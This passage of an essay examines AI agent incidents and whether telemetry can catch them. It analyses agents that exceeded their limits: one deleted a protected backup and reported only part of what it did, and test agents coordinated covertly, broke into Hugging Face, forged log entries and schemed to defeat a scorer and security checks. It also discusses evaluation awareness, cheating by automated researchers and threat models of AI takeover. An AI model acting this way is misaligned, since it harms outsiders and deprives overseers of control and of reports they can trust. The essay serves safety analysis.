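| 09:00:12 | List the largest files | Monday backup, 40 GB; Tuesday backup, 41 GB; everything else, 6 GB |
| 09:00:47 | Open the backup policy | Two pages |
| 09:01:30 | Delete the Monday backup | Deleted |
| 09:01:52 | Send a message to the owner | "I have freed 40 GB" |

The policy defines a current backup as any from the past week, so the agent broke its instructions. It may have misunderstood them and assumed that "current" meant the latest. Or it may have known that Monday's backup was off limits and deleted it anyway, because nothing else would free enough space. The deletion looks the same in either case. The agent had opened the policy, which makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, but a model can overlook a sentence in a document it has just opened.

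The chain of thought might show whether the agent knowingly violated the instruction. If the agent wrote that it wasn't supposed to delete the file but had no other option, that would be strong evidence that it did. If it wrote nothing on the subject, the owner could replay the task with an instruction that names Monday's backup. Suppose the agent deletes the file in 80 of 100 runs with the old wording. If it does so in only 2 of 100 runs with the new wording, the old wording probably caused the deletions. If it does so in 78, the agent is probably ignoring the instruction. A fall to 40 would be hard to interpret, because a blunter instruction might also make a disobedient agent more obedient.

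The message to the owner could also help. It is true but incomplete. If the agent had instead claimed to have removed only temporary files, the owner would have reason to suspect that the agent knew it had done something wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators think the agents mainly wanted to find out how an automated scorer worked.

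The scorer belonged to ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of text, the "flag". Some of the flaws can't be used this way, so those tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and used it as a message board. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

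Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They then spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI was not running. A log of their actions alone would have shown hundreds of agents going to enormous trouble when they already had the right answer. Their chains of thought revealed the mistaken belief behind this behaviour.

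### How complete the records were

The investigators' two main records were the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The board held 1.2 million entries because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once reassembled, the entries came to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

At first OpenAI supplied far fewer transcripts, about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much was missing, the investigators picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found the agents behind only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI ran a larger version of this check and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

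OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym run that had used the board and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators drew another 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They identified the likely author of six more, which left one unexplained.

The investigators could make this check because they had two independent records. Researchers who scan a model for hidden faults seldom have a second list to help them count what they missed. The check could find missing agents only if they wrote on this board. Some agents communicated elsewhere, though the investigators believe this was a small share.

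The transcripts also lacked a basic feature of rocket telemetry, the time of each reading. They gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run. To date the actions in between, the investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website, and spaced the intervening steps evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:20 at step 240, they would date step 210 to

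10:00 + (10 ÷ 40) × 20 minutes = 10:05

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. In about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within roughly 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours out. The test overrepresented stretches of transcript with many known times. The estimates are accurate enough to reconstruct the course of a five-day event, but they are less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first, and the investigators could not always tell.

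### Sequence and coordination

The main message board started late on 8 July, and 53 agents posted nearly 1,200 messages in its first three hours. On 10 July an agent found valid Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet. Agents began to break in the next morning. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, although they suspect some outside process shut the agents down. They therefore can't tell whether the agents would have fooled the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

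The evidence of coordination is strong because it does not depend on what any agent was thinking. The investigators could find an assignment on the board, identify the agent that wrote it, and see another agent read it and start the work. One agent sent around a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from that agent.

The agents developed rules for pausing and vetoing each other's work, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of succeeding at their tasks. Wijk and colleagues are less sure how useful this was. The agents sometimes ignored the rules or clashed, and the coordination may have distracted them as well as helped.

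The agents built some telemetry of their own. Their containers, the closed environments in which they ran, occasionally reset to an earlier state, and the agents hoped to exploit this. They first attributed the resets to a shortage of memory, but dropped that explanation when containers with plenty of memory reset too. Several then predicted when the next resets would happen and were wrong. Eventually one agent set up a program that posted regular signals to the board, so that the others could tell when a reset occurred by when the signals stopped. The Mars Polar Lander review board had similarly recommended that future missions transmit data during the critical event.

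### What the agents were trying to find

To study motives, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It could record several reasons for each agent:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
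| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 agents as motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 as motivated mainly by solutions or records. In its own technical report, OpenAI instead described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July, drawing on Hugging Face's account of the attack. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

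At least 86 agents had both reasons, since 97 had the first and 89 had the second, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. An agent might also download records of earlier attempts either because it wanted to copy a solution or because it wanted to learn how the scorer had treated those attempts. Hugging Face's servers would presumably have logged the same download in either case.

The investigators' interpretation seems more likely for agents with impossible tasks, because no legitimate solution existed for them to steal and they could already calculate the flag. But this interpretation relies heavily on the AI model's classifications, which the investigators had no time to check in detail. The difference has some practical importance for OpenAI, because hiding the solutions better would remove much of the temptation for agents that wanted them, but agents that wanted to learn about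 the scorer would still have had a reason to break in.

### Whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules

The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had misunderstood their instructions. ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw. A misunderstanding can't explain two cases. One agent wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where HF stands for Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

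The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that thought the attack was an intended part of their task, and they found none. At least one agent called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it.

A third explanation is that some agents treated messages from other agents as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings, and a researcher suggested to the investigators that this might explain why the agents accepted assignments. Replaying the runs without the messages would test this, but the investigators had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also prevented outsiders from running the most informative experiments. Developers can contain a model and still allow replays if they keep a secure copy and a secure place to run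 it.

The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six considered it. They also found that agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks but seldom discussed deceiving people. In the clearest cases, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files or changes they submitted to Hugging Face.

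This second finding is only partly reassuring, because an agent can give a file a misleading description without writing that it intends to deceive anyone. The investigators also warn that their search could have missed a few much more serious cases.

### False entries in the transcripts

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, they had a reason to falsify them. The investigators found false command results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the transcript shows it printing "SPOOFTEST" and finishing immediately, because a hidden program had run something else in its place.

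The entry had a fixed meaning, and the software that wrote it seems to have copied its input correctly. The failure occurred between the event and the log. Ariane 5's computer failed in a similar way when it treated a diagnostic pattern as the rocket's orientation, but nobody had forged that pattern. Engineers can test a sensor for faults more easily than a log for forgeries, because a good forgery looks like an ordinary entry.

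All the forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. There may have been subtler ones, but an agent had to set up the deception through actions that appeared in its transcript, so it couldn't easily hide the preparations. The investigators also reasoned that if agents had succeeded at something much more ambitious, some intermediate attempts would probably have turned up. Several agents tried to change earlier entries in the real transcripts, but the investigators found no case where one succeeded.

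OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This seems to conflict with the false results in the investigators' transcripts. OpenAI's monitors may read a different log, or OpenAI may have been referring to attempts to rewrite past entries. The difference matters because a monitor that reads falsified results could approve an action that never took place.

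One precaution is to keep a second log on equipment the agent can't reach. If an agent's transcript shows it was idle, but the network log shows thousands of requests from its container during the same period, investigators know that at least one record is wrong.

### AI models as investigators

No human team could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched them, classified behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. This cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

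The model made mistakes that people took some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

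GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Ariane 5's two identical units failed for the same reason, and an AI model reading a transcript of its copy misbehaving might similarly overlook the things that led the copy to misbehave. A model from another company would have been a useful check, though models trained in similar ways could miss some of the same things.

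These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The investigators could trace messages to check an estimate of how many transcripts they had, and they could check their dates against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI. They had no comparable way to check what an agent's main motive was.

### Why the warnings did not stop the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises one of the more uncomfortable findings in OpenAI's report. The company had missed, or failed to act on, several indications that its agents were escaping from their test environments. The delays varied:

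| Event | Began | OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave messages for one another during training | 12 May | An internal team saw such activity around 26 May |
| Agents take control of the shared package store | 26 June | 5 July |
| Agents regain access to the internet | 8 July | 19–20 July |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July |

The main problem was that OpenAI did not make the right decision from log entries it already had and had partly interpreted. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, a day after the agents took control of the package store. Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and identified the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the board's significance in early July.

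On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and they found stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

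Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. This was much better evidence than two matching entries in OpenAI's own logs would have been, because the two companies kept their records separately. The findings also suggest that a shared channel for comparing such records could have shortened the delay.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

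OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to be very persistent, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. Its best evidence concerns the tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22% of them, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. For any given task, the ratio between the two groups is

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

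An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. These two factors are hard to separate because an agent that can't solve its task tends to keep working longer.

OpenAI then looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. It used AI models to review old chains of thought and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by probing their surroundings. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, out-of-bounds probing became more common and unauthorised communication became more serious.

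This makes it likely that training strengthened the behaviour. To find out how much, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without those rewards, which it does not report doing. It did run an easier experiment, giving models the instructions and software from its public coding product. In preliminary tests, they attacked out-of-bounds infrastructure less than 1% as often as they did with the simpler research instructions. As with GPT-4o's sycophancy, changing the instructions could greatly reduce the problem even if no one had fully explained it.

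### The repairs

OpenAI had already attempted one repair before the attack. On 5 and 6 July it took the compromised package store offline, replaced it, removed the shared credentials from new research runs and blocked the route agents had used to take control. It restarted cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had escaped to the internet again by exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw.

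In a narrow sense, the second escape had a new cause, and the first repair had worked. But OpenAI had not removed the impossible tasks from the tests or changed the agents' tendency to look for ways around them. The Comet's fifty modifications also failed because they left the underlying cause in place.

After the July attack OpenAI made much broader changes:

- It shut down the research model, blocked ExploitGym and removed the shared package store from the research system. It is also restricting network access through several independent layers of protection.
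- It is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing, where it previously concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.
- It is adding more training against unauthorised actions, cheating and misuse of communication between agents.
- It is writing clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who may stop a test. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity.

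The last change may matter most, because better monitoring would not have helped on 27 June, when staff saw the alert and let the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built that monitor after learning what to look for, and does not give its rate of false alarms. That rate matters because a team that receives hundreds of false alerts a week may dismiss a true one.

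OpenAI can learn more about the repairs by counting attempted escapes as well as successful ones. If agents stop escaping but try just as often, the new barriers are working but the new training isn't. If attempts also become rare, the training has probably helped, unless the agents have learned to make attempts that the logs don't capture. If an agent later escaped through another unknown flaw, the technical cause would be new, but frequent attempts beforehand would show that the training hadn't stopped agents from trying to escape.

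### What developers should keep

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan divide the causes of incidents into three groups: factors in the system, such as its training data; factors in the context, such as a web page containing malicious instructions; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, they want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agents' tools, and to give investigators access on request. They note that public incident reports usually omit sensitive material such as chains of thought and browsing histories.

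OpenAI's records were good by this standard, but the outside investigators had no times for individual actions and could not run the main model. The missing times would be easy to provide, since a program can timestamp every entry automatically.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the companies that provide these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties have not yet taken effect.

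Article 12 does not specifically require logs to include chains of thought, so a company could comply with it and still be unable to tell a misunderstanding from a knowing violation. It probably would not have covered the July tests either, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a company releases a system. The attack showed that a model can harm outsiders before release.

METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants these investigations to establish the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct the investigations or at least review them.

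The July investigation only partly met this standard. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, but OpenAI set the dates, could remove non-public information from the report, and limited direct quotations from chains of thought to thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating American air crashes.

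The criticism applies most strongly to the diagnosis. The investigators' remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so OpenAI's explanation has not had the independent scrutiny that NASA gave SpaceX's explanation of the CRS-7 failure.

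## Whether readings taken in safe tests hold for more dangerous systems

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could study the records and change its tests. The fourth premise of the telemetry argument is that lessons from such failures must also hold for systems whose failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Applying the lessons to those systems would be a problem even if developers had readings as good as a rocket's.

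### Mars Observer and the limits of known physics

The fullest defence of this premise is Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He argues that people can base a theory of how to survive a superintelligence only on experiments that don't kill everyone, so it has to hold under conditions those experiments couldn't reproduce. Better experiments can't remove the difference between the two settings, because that difference is what makes the experiments safe. A weak AI system that reasons correctly will conclude that it couldn't overpower humanity, but a strong enough one may conclude that it could. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. They may repay the ten because they are honest, or because ten dollars isn't worth stealing.

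One of Yudkowsky's examples is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993. NASA's engineers knew the relevant laws of physics almost exactly, had learned from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and spent years planning. But no test on the ground reproduced eleven months of weightless flight, during which vapour probably leaked through the valves and collected in the pipes. Yudkowsky accepts that the earlier probes taught NASA something, but says "humanity had not learned enough". He thinks AI developers are in a far worse position, since they understand their systems about as well as alchemists understood chemicals.

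Mars Observer is good evidence that people who know the physics can still fail to predict what happens in unfamiliar conditions. It is weaker evidence about whether readings hold in those conditions, because the spacecraft sent none while it was failing. A pressure sensor in the right pipe might have revealed the vapour months earlier, but engineers would have had to think of putting one there.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples, the Viking 1 lander, worked on the surface of Mars for six years, so having only one attempt doesn't make failure inevitable. Yudkowsky agrees, and credits the engineers' caution and sound theory. He thinks an engineer who dismissed the difficulties would have less than a 10% chance of landing a probe. If AI developers had readings as good as a rocket's, and the understanding that goes with them, they would be closer to NASA's position than to an alchemist's. They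 would still fail now and then, which a space agency can tolerate only because losing a spacecraft doesn't endanger the rest of humanity.

### Learning something and learning enough

Commenters on the post collected objections that other researchers had made to earlier versions of the argument. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments. Christiano expects developers to learn a lot by trial and error, as they do in other kinds of research. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, wrote that models may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and improve their methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argued that developers could catch an AI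 system's failed takeover attempt and learn from it.

The strongest version of this reply is a comment, apparently by Marks, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. It describes a series of critical tries. Each level of capability carries some probability of an irreversible catastrophe, which depends heavily on what people have done with weaker models beforehand. They can study those models, use them to do safety research, and make the rest of the world harder to attack. How much this helps depends on how long they have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker models resemble the stronger ones. The series ends either in a catastrophe or when people hand the problem over to AI systems that can manage it properly.

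A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky answered that the question is whether people will learn enough, not whether they will learn anything. If an artist asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, it doesn't help to tell her that selling paintings brings in money. This is a good reply to anyone who is reassured merely because people learn something from experiments, which Yudkowsky doesn't deny, but it doesn't show that they will learn too little. Several commenters concluded that the two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems applies to strong ones, and that historical analogies can't resolve this.

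### How much carries over

Suppose a safety method passes 300 tests on weaker models without a failure. If the dangerous system resembles those models in every way that matters, developers can be 95% confident that the method fails less than about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the system differs in some important way, and that the method fails half the time if it does. Taking 1% as the failure rate in the first case, the overall risk is

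(0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 10.8%

Running ten times as many tests would reduce this only to about 10.1%, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the dangerous system is different. Marks and Yudkowsky could both accept this formula but disagree about the 20% and the 50%.

If there are many critical tries, the risk also has to fall quickly from one to the next. Ten tries with a 2% risk each leave an 82% chance of surviving them all. If the risk starts at 2% and halves with each try, the chance is 96%.

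Telemetry could help with both disputed numbers. Developers might use readings to check whether a new system differs from the old ones, which is relevant to the 20%. They might also use the readings to stop a failure before it becomes irreversible, which would reduce the 50%.

### Catching a failure in time

One commenter placed much of his remaining hope in interpretability because it could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. For this to happen, a reading has to change before the damage is done, and people have to respond quickly enough:

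time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the damage is irreversible

Suppose a monitor takes 30 minutes to alert staff, who need another 30 to rule out a false alarm and 10 to shut the system down. With a total response time of 70 minutes, they can stop a system that needs two hours to copy itself to computers outside the company, but not one that needs 40 minutes, however accurate the monitor is. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

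A gradual warning may still come too late. Yudkowsky's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest. They thought an army would need at least three days to get through it, and probably a week, which would give them time to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans got through before the French could respond, and although they came one battalion after another, France didn't have time to build a better line.

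The people in charge also need to see the reading. According to a commenter on the Chernobyl disaster, at least two people had calculated beforehand how that type of reactor could explode, and the manuals forbade operators to let it get close to those conditions. But the control system didn't display the quantity the operators needed to watch, which a computer in a separate building calculated.

Finally, the means of correcting a system has to keep working when the system fails. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions to fix the mistake. An AI system could disable its off switch on purpose, so developers would want the switch, like a second log, to be on equipment the system can't reach.

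### Following a mechanism from one model to the next

Readings might also show that the cause of a weak model's failure is present in its successors. Suppose researchers find a group of activations that a model uses when it lies to users, and removing them cuts its lies from 30% of answers to 1%. They could then look for the same mechanism in the next model.

Researchers can't reuse the old instrument without checking it, because training may have put the same function in different activations. They need to find the activations again, test the new reading on cases where they already know that the model is lying, and then repeat the removal. If lies again fall from 30% to 1%, the mechanism has probably persisted. If lies fall only to 20%, the new model mostly lies in some other way, and an alarm that monitors the old mechanism would miss most of its lies.

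Some evidence suggests that mechanisms can persist across models. In three different Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues could often change an answer by replacing one hidden reasoning step with another. But a pattern that has held for several models can fail to hold in the next. Astra, for example, was far better than its predecessors at following instructions about its chain of thought.

Rocket engineers can predict better than AI developers when an old result will stop applying. Ariane 5's engineers could have calculated before launch that Ariane 4's alignment software would fail, because they knew what determined the value that grew too large. AI developers who have found the same mechanism in five successive models seldom have a theory of what could remove it from the sixth.

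### Models that recognise a test

A rocket engine may perform differently on a test stand than in flight because of conditions such as the surrounding air pressure. Unlike an engine, an AI model can recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it writes this down, and change its behaviour as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests of how safely models behave. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. In the version OpenAI published, they report that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about the circumstances surrounding a task as reinforcement learning went on, across many kinds of task. The training was meant to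 make the models more capable, so awareness of tests may grow without any developer intending it.

That would make comparisons between generations misleading. Suppose two models behave identically except that the newer one is better at recognising tests:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests it recognises | 80% | 98% |
| Misbehaviour when it recognises a test | 0.5% | 0.5% |
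| Misbehaviour when it thinks the situation is real | 10% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour that testers measure | 2.4% | 0.7% |

The newer model looks more than three times as safe, but both would misbehave 10% of the time in real use. A developer who relied on the trend would become more confident even though the tests had become less informative.

If a model recognizes a test without writing that it does, counting its written mentions of tests will miss this, but its activations might reveal it. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, removing the activation directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of attempted blackmail from zero to about 7%. The difference is too large to plausibly be chance, since no attempts in 180 runs suggests a true rate below about 1.7%.

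Developers could use this method to estimate how a model would behave if it believed a test was real. The estimate would be accurate only if they removed all of the model's recognition that it was being tested, and nothing else. The 7% figure is too low if Sonnet 4.5 had other signs that the scenario was artificial, and could be too high if removing "fictional" disturbed its judgement more generally.

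A model that recognises a test may behave worse than it would otherwise, so test results can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying mainly to learn how they would be scored, and they might have behaved better on an ordinary job with no score.

### What an alarm leaves undone

Developers who detect a problem in time still have to repair it. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an alarm that goes off whenever a model notices that its preferences differ from its operators'. The operators wouldn't learn from the alarm how to make a model that cares about good things. If they trained the model until the alarm stopped, they might only teach it to hide such thoughts.

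Soares and Yudkowsky compare this with hallucination, a model's tendency to make up answers and state them confidently. People have known about the problem for years, but no engineer knows exactly which mechanisms cause it or how to remove them. By contrast, an engineer who learns that a strut broke can fit a stronger one. Soares and Yudkowsky agree that alarms might lead to repairs if people had designed AI systems from a mature theory of intelligence.

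*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* illustrates the difference between having a warning and knowing what to do about it with Titan, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic and imploded in 2023. Its operator could have stopped diving, a remedy that required no engineering insight. Developers can likewise switch off a model they don't know how to repair, as OpenAI did after the July attack. This prevents further harm from that model, but the next one may have the same fault if they train it the same way.

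Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that everyone would stop when an alarm went off, partly because they don't expect clear warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?* they compare AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad but don't realise that mercury is the poison. They think developers have already had several warnings, including an incident in which a version of OpenAI's o1 tried to overwrite its successor's weights.

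### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

Developers can sometimes fix a problem once they can measure it, and AI systems have begun to do this work for them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to a type of jailbreak. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and power seeking.

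For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then read the other agents' results and tried again. The agents knew which benchmarks, or standard tests, determined the score but couldn't see the questions, and they weren't allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers.

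The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 91% afterwards, the score would be

(0.91 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.85

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of

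(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing what one benchmark measured and neglecting the rest.

Anthropic, where Chen and Kirchner did the work, reports that the best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement, depending on the failure. For deception, the average over several runs was 85%, compared with 20% for methods that six experienced researchers proposed. The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because each researcher submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

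For the dispute about transfer, the more relevant results come from conditions that differed from those in which the agents had worked:

| New condition | Result |
|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents had never seen | The leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures |
| Longer conversations, run by an automated auditing tool called Petri | Less misbehaviour in almost every comparison |
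| The same method applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The improvement persisted |

Agents that worked on only one benchmark didn't find methods that generalised.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on Petri to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all its safety training, scored 72%. This supports Marks's suggestion that people can use weaker models to prepare for stronger ones. But Sonnet 5 chose the examples by their effect on the Petri score, so that score isn't an independent check of how well they worked.

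The study shows that detecting a failure can help people repair it. Once the agents could measure a failure, they could reduce it by trial and error, without anyone having to explain which mechanism caused it. But the repairs were incomplete, and a model that is honest in 91% of cases is still dishonest far too often if a single lie could be disastrous.

The study also covered only failures that people already knew how to measure. An earlier version had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which lacked the important restriction "well-characterized". If a failure first appears in a very capable model, or is too rare to show up in tests, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is when OpenAI's models began to reason more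 about their circumstances.

Slow tests would also limit this approach. The agents could try 150 methods because each took about half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt needed a three-day trial, five agents would take 90 days to make 150 attempts, and a more capable model might exist by then.

A monitor found that the automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but some disguised a method that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating. They acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor and the agents were both Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have overlooked some of the same things as the agents.

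Automated research could go wrong even if no agent cheats. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and others, warns that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had made the next model safe. Unnoticed errors are most likely in work that is hard to check, such as deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues chose problems with clear scores partly to avoid such errors.

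After an earlier experiment with automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that automated researchers could also help test and improve evaluations. It also considers what would happen if those researchers were secretly pursuing their own goals. They could then leave a flaw in the evaluation that the next model could exploit, and the people relying on its score would have no reason to look for one.
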